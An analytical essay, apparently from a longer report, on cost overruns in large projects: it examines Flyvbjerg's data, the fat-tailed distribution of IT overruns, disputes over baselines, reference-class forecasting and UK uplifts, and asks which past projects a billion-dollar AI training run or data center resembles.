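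In Flyvbjerg's database, 91.5% of projects went over budget, finished late, or both (strategy+business, *Why do large projects go over budget?*). But slightly under half stayed on budget, as Gardner says in Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023). If both figures describe the same projects, about four in ten stayed on budget but finished late, so the 91.5% is a poor guide to cost overruns alone.

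The Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026) reports that only about 0.5% of projects in a database of more than 22,000 met their budget and schedule and delivered the promised benefits. It also reports that this share has hardly changed since the database held 16,000 projects.

All these figures cover only finished projects. Inside Climate News' *What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles* notes that the book's data omitted the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia because it was still under construction, years behind schedule. Projects cancelled before completion are also excluded because they have no final cost.

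### IT projects: usually on budget, occasionally ruinous

IT's average overrun of 73% is the fourth highest of the 25 project types, yet 59% of IT projects cost no more than planned. The average is high because 18% of IT projects overran by more than 50%, and these cost about five and a half times their estimates on average (a mean overrun of 447%). They add about 80 percentage points to the overall average (18% of 447%), which is more than the full 73%, so the other 82% of projects must have come in below their estimates by roughly 9% on average.

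*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) studied these extremes in 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014. About half of the data came from US federal agencies through freedom-of-information requests. The rest came from 29 firms, including software suppliers and consultancies that reported on their clients' projects. The researchers had asked 367 firms, and those that agreed may well be the better-run ones. The data included both an estimate and a final cost for 4,677 projects.

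In this study, "overrun" means actual cost divided by estimated cost, so 1.0 is exactly on budget. The mean overrun was 1.8, or 80% over budget, and the median was 1.0. The mean was 1.4 for private-sector projects and 2.1 for public ones. The median estimate was $700,000 and the largest was $594 million, so none of the projects was expected to cost a billion dollars.

A distribution has a fat tail when extreme outcomes are common enough to dominate the average. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that the projects that had at least doubled in cost, 495 in all, fit a particular kind of fat tail called a power law. Among these projects, the share whose cost ratio exceeds x is approximately

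(x / 2)^(−1.3), for x above 2.

By this formula, 41% of the projects that reached twice their estimate also reached four times, 12% reached ten times and 5% reached twenty times. If overruns followed a normal distribution, as human height does, costs of ten or twenty times the estimate would practically never occur.

The study gives the tail exponent as 2.3, which is one more than the 1.3 in the formula because it describes the density of projects at a given cost ratio instead of the share above it. A lower exponent means a fatter tail. At 2.3, projects become about 2.5 times rarer each time the cost ratio doubles. Each doubling therefore adds about 19% less to the mean than the one before, so the mean is finite. At 2 or lower, each doubling adds at least as much as the one before, so the distribution has no finite mean. The variance is infinite for any exponent of 3 or lower, including 2.3.

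Flyvbjerg and colleagues go further and write that "the average cost overrun for IT projects does not exist". This doesn't follow from their main result, because a power law with an exponent of 2.3 has a mean. The mean fails to exist only when the exponent is 2 or lower. They base the claim on the far end of the tail, where the exponent fell below 2 when they counted only projects above some cut-off between 7.1 and 18.8 times the estimate. The fitted formula implies that fewer than a hundred projects exceed even the lowest of these cut-offs. The main exponent is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.20 across repeated resamples of the data, so a value of 2 is not far outside the plausible range.

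The average overrun also can't literally be infinite, because every company and government has a limited budget and will cancel a project at some point. The data leave out cancelled projects. With a tail this fat, a published average depends heavily on which extreme cases happen to be in the sample. The largest ratio in the data, 280, comes from a small software job with a budget of $1,500 that cost $425,000. That one job accounts for 6 of the 80 percentage points in the average overrun of all 4,677 projects.

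This helps to explain why earlier researchers disagreed so much. In the studies that Flyvbjerg and colleagues reviewed, average cost overruns ranged from 10% in a sample of 89 projects to 67% in a sample of 72. McKinsey and Oxford researchers put the average for large IT projects at 45%. A small sample usually misses the worst cases, so its average is too low, but if it happens to include one, its average is too high. The largest overrun to expect also grows with the sample, about sixfold when the number of projects grows tenfold. The median and the share of projects with overruns above 50% are much more stable.

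The researchers' proposed explanation is that the parts of an IT system depend on each other, so a problem in one part spreads to the rest. They simulated a system of 300 components, let one component overrun by a random amount, and passed the overrun on to every component connected to it. Over 5,000 runs, the total costs had a tail with an exponent of 2.5, close to the exponent in the real data. This makes the explanation plausible, but it is weak evidence, because the researchers took the upper limit on the first component's overrun, 280 times its planned cost, from the real data and had no observations of how problems spread in actual projects.

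### Optimism and deception

Flyvbjerg attributes overruns to two root causes: optimism bias, when planners believe their own low estimate, and strategic misrepresentation, when promoters deliberately understate the cost. In an interview for KHL's *Megaprojects*, he calls these causes "psychology" and "power" and says they are the same even for completely different kinds of project.

Flyvbjerg's view of the relative importance of optimism and lying has changed. In 2002, he and his colleagues rejected optimism as a main cause of low estimates and concluded that lying explained the data best, though they said they had not provided final proof. They argued that honest errors should fall on both sides of the true cost, but 86% of the estimates were too low. They also argued that honest forecasters should learn from experience, but estimates had not improved in 70 years. By 2009, Flyvbjerg and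 colleagues treated the two causes as complementary.

The most direct evidence for deception comes from interviews. In the 1980s the planning researcher Martin Wachs spoke to officials, consultants and planners who had worked on American public transport projects. Many told him they had to "cook" their forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One had repeatedly lowered the estimated costs and raised the projected passenger numbers for a local politician competing for a federal grant. When the project turned out badly, the politician blamed the staff's forecasts. Flyvbjerg and two colleagues later heard similar accounts, including from a planner who said, "You will often as a planner know the real costs". Wachs admitted most of his evidence was circumstantial, and interviews with a small group can't show how common the practice is.

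The Sydney Opera House cost 102 million Australian dollars, about 1,400% more than its published budget of 7 million. The premier of New South Wales, who wanted construction to begin before an election, had published that budget. According to the architect's son, it was an eighth of the real budget, which the building exceeded by only about 100%. On his account, politics caused most of the overrun, but the real budget was still far too low.

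The evidence for optimism comes mostly from psychological experiments such as those on the planning fallacy. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also describe a related effect called anchoring, in which people start from a given number and adjust it too little. In one experiment, property agents valued a house after seeing an asking price that the researchers had raised or lowered by up to 11%. The asking price influenced the agents' valuations, although the agents denied it. In a large project, the first plan can act as an anchor, and planners then add too small a reserve for surprises.

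Evidence from industry fits this account. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined 44 pioneering chemical plants owned by companies such as 3M, Du Pont and Texaco. The plants cost more than twice their initial estimates, and the estimates at every later stage were still too low. These companies were spending their own money, so deception seems less likely, though managers inside a company also compete for funds.

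The way governments choose projects could explain why most estimates are too low, even if neither cause were at work. Suppose every proposed railway will cost $100 million, and honest engineers are equally likely to estimate $80 million or $120 million. If the government builds only those with an estimate below $100 million, every railway it builds will overrun by 25%, even though the engineers' estimates are right on average. Experience wouldn't remove this pattern unless someone corrected for the selection. Flyvbjerg himself has written that the projects that look best on paper get built, so it is hard to separate selection from bias in his data.

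The IT figures also don't fit easily with a single explanation for all projects. If planners everywhere were too optimistic or dishonest, most IT projects should go over budget, but about half come in at or below their estimates. Flyvbjerg and colleagues explain the extreme cases by how the systems work, with problems spreading through connected components, rather than by the planners' motives.

### The dispute over baselines and samples

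In 2018 Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, who study construction costs, attacked this research as "myths" and "fake news". Flyvbjerg and 13 co-authors replied in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, accusing the two of "statistical ineptitude". The two sides also disagreed about measurement.

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui preferred to measure overruns against the budget at the signing of the construction contract, when the parties know much better what they are going to build. They argued that the budget at the decision to build is the wrong baseline because the design is still incomplete and no international standard sets how detailed the estimate has to be. A government that approves projects early will therefore appear to have larger overruns than one that waits, even if both build equally well.

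Costs may also rise because the project changes after approval. Los Angeles, for example, paid more for a light-rail line after adding safer crossings, better sidewalks and new fences. The appendix *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?* lists design changes, added scope and inflation as recurring explanations in reviews of large projects. On this view, much of what Flyvbjerg calls underestimation is the added cost of a different and often better project.

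Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that the right baseline depends on the question. The contract budget is suitable for judging a builder, but a parliament or board decides before the contract exists, so only the earlier estimate shows whether its decision was well informed. They also argued that changes in scope are predictable. Planners know from other projects that safety rules, difficult ground and new demands will add to the cost, yet they repeatedly leave these out of the estimate. Promoters sometimes do this deliberately and introduce the expensive parts one at a time.

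This reply is convincing about forecasting, because a forecast of a project's final cost has to include later changes, whatever their cause. But an overrun doesn't prove that anyone was biased if the extra money was spent on a better railway, so the reply is less convincing about blame.

The other main issue was whether the 258 transport projects were a representative sample. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui argued that they were not, and cited the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, which had found that most Australian transport projects came in close to their announced costs. Of the 542 projects in its dataset, 34% had gone over budget. If that share is typical, Flyvbjerg's 86% is far too high.

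Flyvbjerg and colleagues found serious problems in the Australian figures. For the 68% of projects without data on early costs, the institute had assumed there were no early overruns. It had also removed 56 projects with very large overruns as outliers, more than a tenth of the dataset. In a set of 51 projects for which the institute's researchers had collected the data themselves, 65% had gone over budget and the average overrun was 52%, almost twice Flyvbjerg's 28%. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also noted that Love's own study had found overruns in 95% of 58 Australian projects, even though it used the later baseline.

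They conceded, as they had in 2002, that their sample was not representative. They had included every project with reliable data, and they expected this to make overruns look too small, because well-run projects keep better records and managers with bad results have reason to hide those results. That is plausible, but they haven't tested it. They also argued that the sample must be large enough because the results are statistically significant. But significance only shows that chance is unlikely to explain the results. It doesn't correct for differences between the sampled projects and those left out, however large the sample is.

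Outsiders can't settle the question because the database is not freely accessible. Flyvbjerg and colleagues explain that many organizations provide data only under a confidentiality agreement. The economist Timo Välilä also notes that none of the articles based on the database explains exactly how costs were adjusted for inflation (Välilä (2024), in *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database*), though he considers the database's value for research on forecasting errors beyond question. It seems safe to conclude that, for most project types, overruns are more common than savings and the average overrun is well above zero, but an exact figure such as 34% for rail deserves less trust.

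### Can a low estimate be a good thing?

The economist Albert Hirschman raised a different objection in 1967, before Flyvbjerg collected his data. In "The Principle of the Hiding Hand", he argued that people underestimate both the difficulties of a project and their own ability to solve them. They therefore begin worthwhile projects that they would have rejected if they had known the true cost. By the time they discover the obstacles, it is too late to turn back, and they find solutions they could not have foreseen. On this view, a large overrun can be part of a success, and more accurate estimates would have prevented some good projects.

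The argument works only if the benefits exceed expectations by enough to make up for the extra cost. Flyvbjerg replies that benefits usually fall short of expectations. In a study of 44 urban railways, he and his colleagues report that costs were 45% above the estimate on average and passenger numbers were about 50% below the forecast. In 2016 he studied a much larger group of projects in eight sectors and again found that the average project cost more and delivered smaller benefits than estimated.

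Part of Hirschman's case still holds after Välilä's criticism. The database records how many people used a project in its first year compared with the forecast, but not how much the project was worth to them. A railway with expected benefits of five times its cost would still be worth building if the cost rose by 45% and the benefits fell by half, since the benefits would be about 1.7 times the cost. Välilä simulated projects with forecast errors as large as those Flyvbjerg reports and found that the projects did not necessarily make society worse off.

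## Reference-class forecasting and its record

Reference-class forecasting uses the overruns of similar past projects to correct a new project's cost estimate. The forecaster doesn't need to know whether optimism, dishonesty or selection caused those overruns, as long as the same causes affect the new project.

Flyvbjerg divides the procedure into three steps. The planner first chooses a reference class, a set of past projects similar enough to compare with the new one and numerous enough for statistics. The planner then sorts these projects from the lowest overrun to the highest to get a distribution, which shows what share of them stayed within any given percentage. Finally, the planner places the new project in this distribution. Unless there is evidence that it will go better or worse than the others, its chance of overrunning by more than 30% is the share of past projects that did so.

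Flyvbjerg (2009) explains in *Survival of the Un-fittest* that reference-class forecasting moves the best guess toward the average of the class and widens the range around it to match the spread of the class. The wider range matters because people are usually too sure of their estimates. Kahneman and Tversky reported that when people gave a range they were 98% sure contained the true value, the true value typically fell outside it in more than 25% of cases.

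### The British uplifts of 2004

In 2003 the British Treasury concluded that officials planning public projects were systematically too optimistic, and told them to adjust their estimates using data from past projects. The Department for Transport hired Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi to work out the adjustments for transport, and published them in August 2004. From then on, local authorities had to use them when applying for funding. The adjustments, called uplifts, are percentages added to an estimate to reduce the risk of overrun to a chosen level.

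Flyvbjerg and Cowi plotted the cost overruns of 172 completed road projects on a cumulative curve, which shows the share of projects that stayed at or below each overrun. 40% of the roads had an overrun of at most 10%, and 80% had an overrun of at most 32%. A planner who accepts a 20% risk of overrun needs a budget that would have been enough for 80% of past roads, so the uplift added to the estimate is 32%. A motorway estimated at £100 million then gets a budget of £132 million. The uplift is 15% for a 50% risk and 45% for a 10% risk.

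The rail uplifts were 40% for a 50% risk of overrun, 57% for a 20% risk and 68% for a 10% risk. For a line estimated at £4 billion, the 40% uplift gives a budget of £5.6 billion and the 68% uplift gives £6.7 billion. The government would have to set aside another £1.1 billion to reduce the chance of an overrun from one in two to one in ten.

The department later commissioned new figures from a much larger set of projects. Oxford Global Projects, a consultancy whose database includes Flyvbjerg's, reported them in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020).

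| Project type | Projects in 2004 | Projects in 2020 | Uplift for 50% risk, 2004 and 2020 | Uplift for 20% risk, 2004 and 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 977 | 15%, 16% | 32%, 47% |
| Rail | 46 | 355 | 40%, 19% | 57%, 60% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 117 | 23%, 20% | 55%, 62% |

With the new figures, the uplift that leaves a 50% chance of overrun on the £4 billion line falls from 40% (£1.6 billion) to 19% (£760 million), so the original uplift was about twice what the larger sample supports. The rail data run only from 1964 to 2011, so better estimating after 2004 can't explain much of this fall. Most of it probably comes from adding projects that the original reference class lacked.

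Flyvbjerg recommends the 50% uplift (the median overrun) for a funder with many projects, because savings on some can pay for overruns on others. But the total cost of a portfolio depends on the mean overrun, which is higher than the median. In the 2020 rail data, the median is 19% and the mean is 30%, even though Oxford Global Projects excluded the most extreme 5% at each end before calculating the mean. A government that added 19% to every railway's estimated cost should therefore expect to run short overall.

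### Correcting for what the forecaster knows

Under the British uplifts, railway planners with good reason to expect few problems add the same 40% as planners without such a reason, unless they can show that they estimate costs better than the planners of the projects in the reference class did.

Kahneman and Tversky's original procedure has five steps and makes more use of the forecaster's own judgment. After choosing a class and assessing its distribution, the forecaster makes an intuitive estimate for the case at hand. The fourth step is to assess how well such estimates predict differences between cases in the class. The forecaster then moves the estimate toward the class average:

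corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. The forecaster keeps the intuitive estimate if ρ is 1 and uses the class average if ρ is 0. If records of past predictions exist, the forecaster can calculate ρ from them. Otherwise, Kahneman and Tversky suggest estimating how often the forecaster could tell which of two cases will have the higher outcome. If that share is p, then 2p − 1 is a rough substitute for ρ.

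In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type sell 4,000 on average. The publisher thinks he could pick the better-selling of two manuscripts 80% of the time, so ρ is about 0.6. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies.

The range for a single case is the range for its class multiplied by √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. With a correlation of 0.4, the best guess should be 40% as far from the class average as the forecaster's initial estimate, but the range is still 92% as wide as the range for the class. A forecaster may therefore have enough information to move the best guess well away from the class average, but still need to give almost the full range. The formula assumes roughly normal distributions, so it would be unreliable for IT projects and other classes whose overruns have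 a fat tail.

The same correction works for overruns. Suppose engineers expect a railway to exceed its estimate by 5%, and the class average is 45%. If their past predictions had a correlation of 0.3 with the outcomes, the corrected overrun would be 33%. Applying the same uplift to every project is equivalent to setting the correlation to zero. That is reasonable if nobody has recorded how well planners can tell good projects from bad ones, and it stops promoters from arguing for a smaller uplift. But it discards useful information if planners can partly tell them apart.

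An expert might object that corrected estimates stay close to the average and almost never predict an exceptional outcome. Kahneman and Tversky replied that a fallible forecaster can correctly predict a few exceptional outcomes only by wrongly predicting many others. They also stressed that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure.

### Comparisons with other methods

*Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compared the method with two common alternatives, Monte Carlo simulation and earned value management. Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly draws random values for the uncertain parts of a project and adds them up. Earned value management forecasts the final cost from the spending and progress so far. Reference-class forecasting performed best for both cost and time.

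According to Oxford Global Projects, Batselier and Vanhoucke tested reference-class forecasting on 56 construction projects and measured the average size of the percentage error. They tried four reference classes, ranging from a whole sector to projects by the same company, and the narrowest class gave the most accurate cost forecasts. The method's forecasts were also the most stable, but this means little because it makes one forecast before the project starts and never changes it. Its advantage early in a project is more useful, because managers can still act on the forecast then.

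The same review covers a larger test by Bayram and Al-Jibouri, who used 420 buildings in Turkey. They calculated uplifts from three quarters of the projects and applied them to the rest, which made the conventional estimates more accurate. Reference-class forecasting was the best of the methods tested when it started from a rough estimate made before the design. Once the design was finished, a simple regression and a type of neural network did better.

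The review also includes less favorable results. For infrastructure in Saudi Arabia, Allaheim and colleagues found that a model based on the causes of past overruns was more accurate than both reference-class forecasting and a fixed 10% reserve. In a study of 65 projects at one chemical company, Walczak and Majchrzak concluded that the method suits only large projects that fall into uniform groups. Oxford Global Projects still call reference-class forecasting best practice for the early stages of a project. They have an interest in that conclusion, though they also expect the method to be most accurate when combined with detailed estimates of the project itself.

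Some evidence for the outside view in general also comes from political forecasting. Chang and colleagues studied 399 forecasters and found that training in probabilistic reasoning made them more accurate. Using comparison classes and base rates contributed most to the improvement. The study doesn't test the uplifts.

More recent work has concentrated on the method's limits. *The C-BA method* (2025), by Mariani, Cellerino and colleagues, summarizes several of these studies. Zani and colleagues found in 2024 that reference-class forecasting becomes the worst way to set a reserve when the class is not specific enough. In a 2025 study of Swiss highways, Zani and Adey objected that it produces a single uplift instead of a range for different levels of certainty. The criticism is fair for simplified versions, but the British curves give an uplift for every level of risk. Mariani and colleagues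 propose using an algorithm to group 90 megaprojects by past behavior. Their method compares a project with its group but doesn't produce an exact forecast, so it can't directly replace an uplift.

### The Hong Kong roadworks study

*Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's major roadworks projects* (Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok, 2016) used data on 25 road projects that each cost more than 100 million Hong Kong dollars. The uplifts depended strongly on when the government made the estimate. When officials first accepted a project, its estimate needed an uplift of 13% for a 50% risk of overrun and 44% for a 20% risk. By the time the project was ready for tender, those uplifts were −1% and 14%. Adding the early uplift to a late estimate would therefore make the forecast worse.

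In the British figures from Oxford Global Projects, by contrast, the uplift for a 50% risk of overrun is the same at all three planning stages, and only the larger uplifts shrink as planning proceeds. For rail, the uplift for a 20% risk falls from 121% to 77% and then to 60%. The differences between stages are exactly the same for roads, for bridges and tunnels, and for buildings. This suggests that the consultancy applied the same adjustment to every project type, so the figures for the earlier stages are weaker evidence than they appear in the table of results.

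The Hong Kong researchers also checked their uplifts with leave-one-out validation. For each of the 18 projects, they calculated uplifts from the other 17 and checked whether these would have covered the removed project's cost. The 50% uplift was enough in 9 of the 18 cases and the 20% uplift in 14, or 78%. They concluded that the reference class was robust.

This result is almost no evidence of whether the method can forecast. When each of any 18 different numbers is compared with the median of the other 17, the nine lower numbers always fall below that median and the nine higher ones above it, so the first result had to be 9 out of 18. For the same reason, the way the researchers calculated the 20% uplift allowed only 13 or 14 successes. Random numbers would have passed the test just as well. A real test would apply uplifts from older projects to newer ones.

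### The Edinburgh tram

The first recorded use of the British uplifts was for a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. In 2004 the promoters estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for risk and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The engineering firm Arup, which reviewed the plan for the Scottish Parliament, applied the official rail uplifts to the base cost and got £357 million for a 50% risk of overrun and £400 million for a 20% risk.

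*Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2018) describes how the promoters later found ways to use smaller adjustments. In 2005 they classified the tram as standard civil engineering, a category whose 44% uplift was based on three road projects. They reduced this to 24% because they had made progress in managing 237 identified risks, although they could not know how well they had managed them until construction.

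The final business case of 2007 had a reserve of 15% of construction cost and no separate uplift for optimism. The promoters were 90% certain that this would be enough, whereas the official rail data implied a reserve of about 70% for the same certainty. The tram overran by 52% in constant prices.

A 52% overrun is not extreme for a railway. It lies between the 2004 uplifts for a 50% and a 20% risk of overrun. If Flyvbjerg and Budzier measured it from the £498 million budget, which included a £49 million reserve, the final cost was about 69% above the base estimate. That is close to the uplift for a 10% risk. In both cases the official data showed the danger much better than the promoters' own analysis did.

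But a single outcome can't show whether a distribution was right. The tram also had an inquiry because it had gone badly wrong, and high uplifts will always look good on projects selected because they went badly. The case is better evidence of how easily promoters can argue an uplift down.

### Reserves that get spent

Flyvbjerg acknowledges that a large reserve may tempt managers to spend it. The uplift would then cause some of the extra cost it was meant to predict. It could also distort later data. Researchers compare the final cost with an estimate that excludes reserves, so money spent only because it was available would count as an overrun and help keep uplifts high.

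In Hong Kong, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no strong evidence of this. Half the projects cost less than their first approved budget. To reduce the temptation, they suggest dividing control of the money. A contract manager could spend a reserve of 10% and the project manager another 10%, while a central office would hold a further 20%. Even unspent reserves can be wasteful. Hong Kong's early budgets, including reserves, tended to be too high, which tied up money the government could have used elsewhere.

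This problem affects budgets but not an outsider's forecast of AI training costs, because adding 40% to such a forecast doesn't give any company more money to spend.

### Small classes and rare outcomes

An uplift for a low risk of overrun depends on the few worst projects in the class. In the original rail class of 46 projects, the 68% uplift for a 10% risk depended on roughly the five largest overruns, so it was much less precise than it looks. If the 46 projects were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the true uplift would extend from about the ninth-largest overrun to the largest.

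Edinburgh's promoters had compared their tram with only seven other light-rail projects, none of which had overrun by more than 25%. This was weak reassurance, because even if one project in five overruns by more than 57%, as the official data implied, seven independent projects would include no such overrun about 21% of the time.

Oxford Global Projects considers fewer than 20 projects too few for the method, and 20 to 30 enough for useful results. It had only six UK bridge and tunnel projects, which gave an uplift of 107% for a 20% risk of overrun, compared with 62% for the full international class. A larger class gives a steadier figure but usually includes less similar projects.

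Even an accurate uplift doesn't show how much projects will cost when they exceed the uplifted budget. For IT projects, Oxford Global Projects recommends adding 50% to the estimate to leave a 20% risk of overrun. In Flyvbjerg's data, the IT projects that overran by more than 50% exceeded their estimates by 447% on average. A company that could survive a 50% overrun but not a cost five times its estimate would also need to know about these cases.

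### Errors that change once people know about them

The method assumes that new estimates will be wrong in the same way as old ones, but the Hong Kong data suggest that the errors can change. Estimates there became more accurate over time, and apparently improved after 1993, when the government introduced a standard way of pricing risks. Flyvbjerg and colleagues therefore left older projects out of the reference class. They also quote a British transport official who said in 2012 that the uplifts had become "too high against the actual delivery". That was one person's impression, but we would expect it if planners had learned from the earlier overruns.

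Newer data can correct for such learning, but only after a delay. The final cost of a road approved today may not be known for a decade, and by then planners may have changed their methods again.

Planners who know that the government will add 57% to every estimate may also submit lower estimates to keep the total attractive. Flyvbjerg concedes that the method has little potential where low estimates are deliberate, because the people making them don't want greater accuracy. He recommends independent reviews and penalties for misleading forecasts, including criminal ones in some cases. Independence also matters when choosing the reference class. In a case study that Mariani and colleagues cite, Themsen found that experts using the method still let their own biases influence which past projects they selected.

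## Which past projects resemble a training run

A billion-dollar training run is an IT project, a megaproject (usually defined as one with a budget above a billion dollars), and a private company's purchase of computing time. Past projects in these three categories have different records of overrun, so a forecaster has to choose a category before looking up an uplift.

### The reference class problem

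Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. A smoker who runs marathons has an above-average risk of dying young if we go by other smokers, and a below-average risk if we go by other marathon runners. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Alan Hájek explains that we can classify an event in various ways, and its probability can change with the classification. Many philosophers consider this fatal to frequentism, the theory that a probability is a frequency in a set of cases. Hájek argues that versions of the rival theories have the same problem, including the theory that probabilities are degrees of belief. A forecaster therefore can't escape it by relying on judgment instead of statistics.

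Hájek thinks we can solve part of the problem by tying every probability to a description. If a project is both an IT project and a private one, the chance of an overrun for an IT project and the chance for a private project can differ and still both be correct. But he accepts that this doesn't settle which one to act on.

No past project shares every known feature with the first billion-dollar training run. Requiring fewer shared features adds cases but makes them less similar, and the overrun data can't show when to stop dropping features. The data show that IT projects overrun by more than roads, but not whether a training run is more like an IT project or a road. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (Locatelli, 2018) concludes that reference-class forecasting doesn't apply to a nuclear plant whose design differs radically from earlier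 ones. Designers of fusion power plants have a similar difficulty. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) finds no past fleet of fusion plants, and describes how designers have therefore begun to borrow overrun statistics from other large projects.

*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can keep the problem small for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. This may help a government that funds hundreds of roads, but someone forecasting the largest training run of 2027 has only one case.

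People now also use the term "outside view" for extrapolated trends, deference to experts and a general distrust of strange-sounding predictions, which tends to hide all this. Much of the evidence for the outside view comes from cases like the students' theses, where the new case is clearly the same kind as the old ones. That evidence doesn't support comparing a training run to a railway. A stricter rule is to put a case in a class only if it differs from the members no more than they differ from each other, and to call anything looser an analogy. By this rule, a training run doesn't belong with nuclear plants. It might belong with IT projects, but mainly because that class is so mixed.

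Flyvbjerg disagrees with planners who think their project is too unusual to compare with others. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) describes "uniqueness bias", the tendency to see a project as more singular than it is, which leads planners to learn little from other projects and to underestimate risks. *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013), responding to the forecasters of one rail scheme, argues that projects only need to be statistically similar. Two railways may differ in route and terrain and still be equally likely to overrun. This argument holds for railways because Flyvbjerg measured many of them and found the similarity. Nobody has published such measurements for training runs, so applying the argument to them assumes a similarity that a forecaster would first need to establish.

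### A training run compared with five kinds of project

Four features seem likely to affect whether a project exceeds its budget: whether the builders have built one like it before, whether it is made of separate modules, whether they can stop early and keep something useful, and whether they set the budget before or after the design. The table gives a rough classification with many exceptions.

| Project | Repeated? | Modular? | Useful if stopped early? | Budget and design |
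|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Familiar procedure, record size | Identical chips, closely linked | Yes, as a weaker model | Budget often first |
| IT project | Partly, many are custom-made | Partly | Sometimes | Budget often before full design |
| Nuclear plant | Rarely | Little | No | Design first, often incomplete |
| Solar farm | Yes | Yes | Yes, with less power | Budget after design |
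| Scientific instrument | Rarely | Little | Rarely | Budget often before the technology is ready |
| Data center | Increasingly | Largely | After each building | Budget after an outline design |

A training run repeats the same kind of calculation many thousands of times, and a large developer trains several models a year with much the same software. This is more like factory production than building a railway. But the largest run is bigger than anything the developer has done before, which can cause new problems. For example, with ten times as many chips of the same reliability, chip failures are ten times as frequent.

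Engineers define a module as a unit whose parts depend strongly on each other and only weakly on other units. Solar panels are modular because a broken one doesn't stop the rest. The identical chips used in a training run are also modular hardware, but the computation isn't modular because the chips keep exchanging results. One failure can stop thousands of them until the software restarts from a saved copy of the model.

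Such a failure usually loses only the work done since the last saved copy, plus the time to restart. If a 95-day run fails once a day and each failure loses two hours, the run takes about 8% longer. By contrast, Flyvbjerg and colleagues think that in some IT projects one component's problems spread to the others and multiply the cost. A design fault that makes the developer start again would be much more expensive, but that expense counts as development cost.

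**Stopping early.** A half-finished tunnel is useless, so its owner usually pays whatever it costs to finish. A developer that runs out of budget halfway through pretraining still has a working model, though a weaker one than planned. It may also be weaker than a model from a run planned to be that short, because developers usually adjust a run's settings to its expected length. The developer can therefore choose between spending more and accepting a weaker model, but overrun data record only the cost.

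Railway engineers design a line and then estimate its price. AI developers often decide first how much computation they can afford, then use scaling laws to choose the number of parameters and the amount of data. This makes the budget hard to exceed by accident, because the developer can train on less data if the chips run more slowly than expected.

No class in the table matches a training run on all four features. Solar farms are the closest match on early stopping, but their parts are far more independent than a training run's. IT projects are closer in how much their components depend on each other, but an unfinished payroll system may be worthless. Scientific instruments also try to do something for the first time, but a telescope with only half its mirror can't be used as a smaller telescope.

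### Why modular projects might overrun less

*Four Ways to Scale Up* (Flyvbjerg 2021) bases its case for modularity partly on a school-building program that Flyvbjerg helped plan in Nepal in the 1990s. The program built 20,000 schools and classrooms from three basic designs for sites of different steepness. Builders could apply what they learned in one district to the next, and the program finished years ahead of schedule.

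Flyvbjerg gives two reasons for such results. People learn from each module they build, and they can test a few modules before committing to the whole project. Modules can also be useful before the project is complete. Tesla started building its Nevada battery factory in late 2014 and began production in a finished part of it within a year. When the factory formally opened in July 2016, only 3 of its 21 blocks were complete. Flyvbjerg says server farms, like wind and solar farms, can grow this way.

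Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, tested the idea on 11,011 projects of 23 types. They classified solar power, wind power, electricity transmission and pipelines as modular and everything else as "other". Modular projects overran by 12% on average and the others by 54%. Costs exceeded estimates by more than half in 8% of the modular projects and 19% of the others. Among the largest overruns, modular projects became about six times rarer each time the ratio of actual to estimated cost doubled, while the others became about twice as rare.

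The test is weaker than these numbers make it look. Flyvbjerg and colleagues acknowledge that there is no accepted way to measure modularity, so they chose the modular group by judgment. They chose it from a list of project types ranked by average overrun, and it consists of the four types with the lowest. Those four would have done better than the rest whether or not modularity mattered. The dividing line falls between pipelines, with an average overrun of 14%, and roads, with 15%. IT projects also raise the average for the "other" group from 33% to 54%.

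The theory may still be right, since solar farms consist of identical parts and stay close to budget. A training run has some of the same advantages, because developers train small models before a large one and learn from each, much as the Nepalese builders learned from each district. But the small models are only tests, and a developer can't combine twenty of them into a large one the way twenty finished schools count toward a program of 20,000. The final run is still a single long computation at a size that nobody has tried.

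### The data center as a separate project

The building that houses the chips is a much more ordinary project. It needs a site, permits, contractors and a power connection. Its owner can use it for many training runs and for serving finished models to customers.

An AI campus in Saline Township, Michigan, has become a well-known example of rising costs. The developer Related Digital is building it for the cloud company Oracle as part of OpenAI's Stargate program. In November 2025, *OpenAI Plans $7B Data Center Near Ann Arbor* (Construction Owners, 2025) put the expected cost at more than $7 billion. A month later, Michigan Public (2025) described it as a $10 billion project, and in April 2026 Related Digital (2026) announced financing for a $16 billion campus. *A data center went from a $7 billion price tag* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that a spokesperson did not respond to questions about the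 difference.

The campus didn't get any bigger. The first plan had three single-story buildings of 550,000 square feet each, or 1.65 million in total. ENR still describes three single-story buildings with more than 1.6 million square feet at the $16 billion price. Related Digital, the developer, lists the same three buildings and a capacity of over one gigawatt on its project page, *Saline Township*. The equipment inside the buildings and the costs included in the price may have changed.

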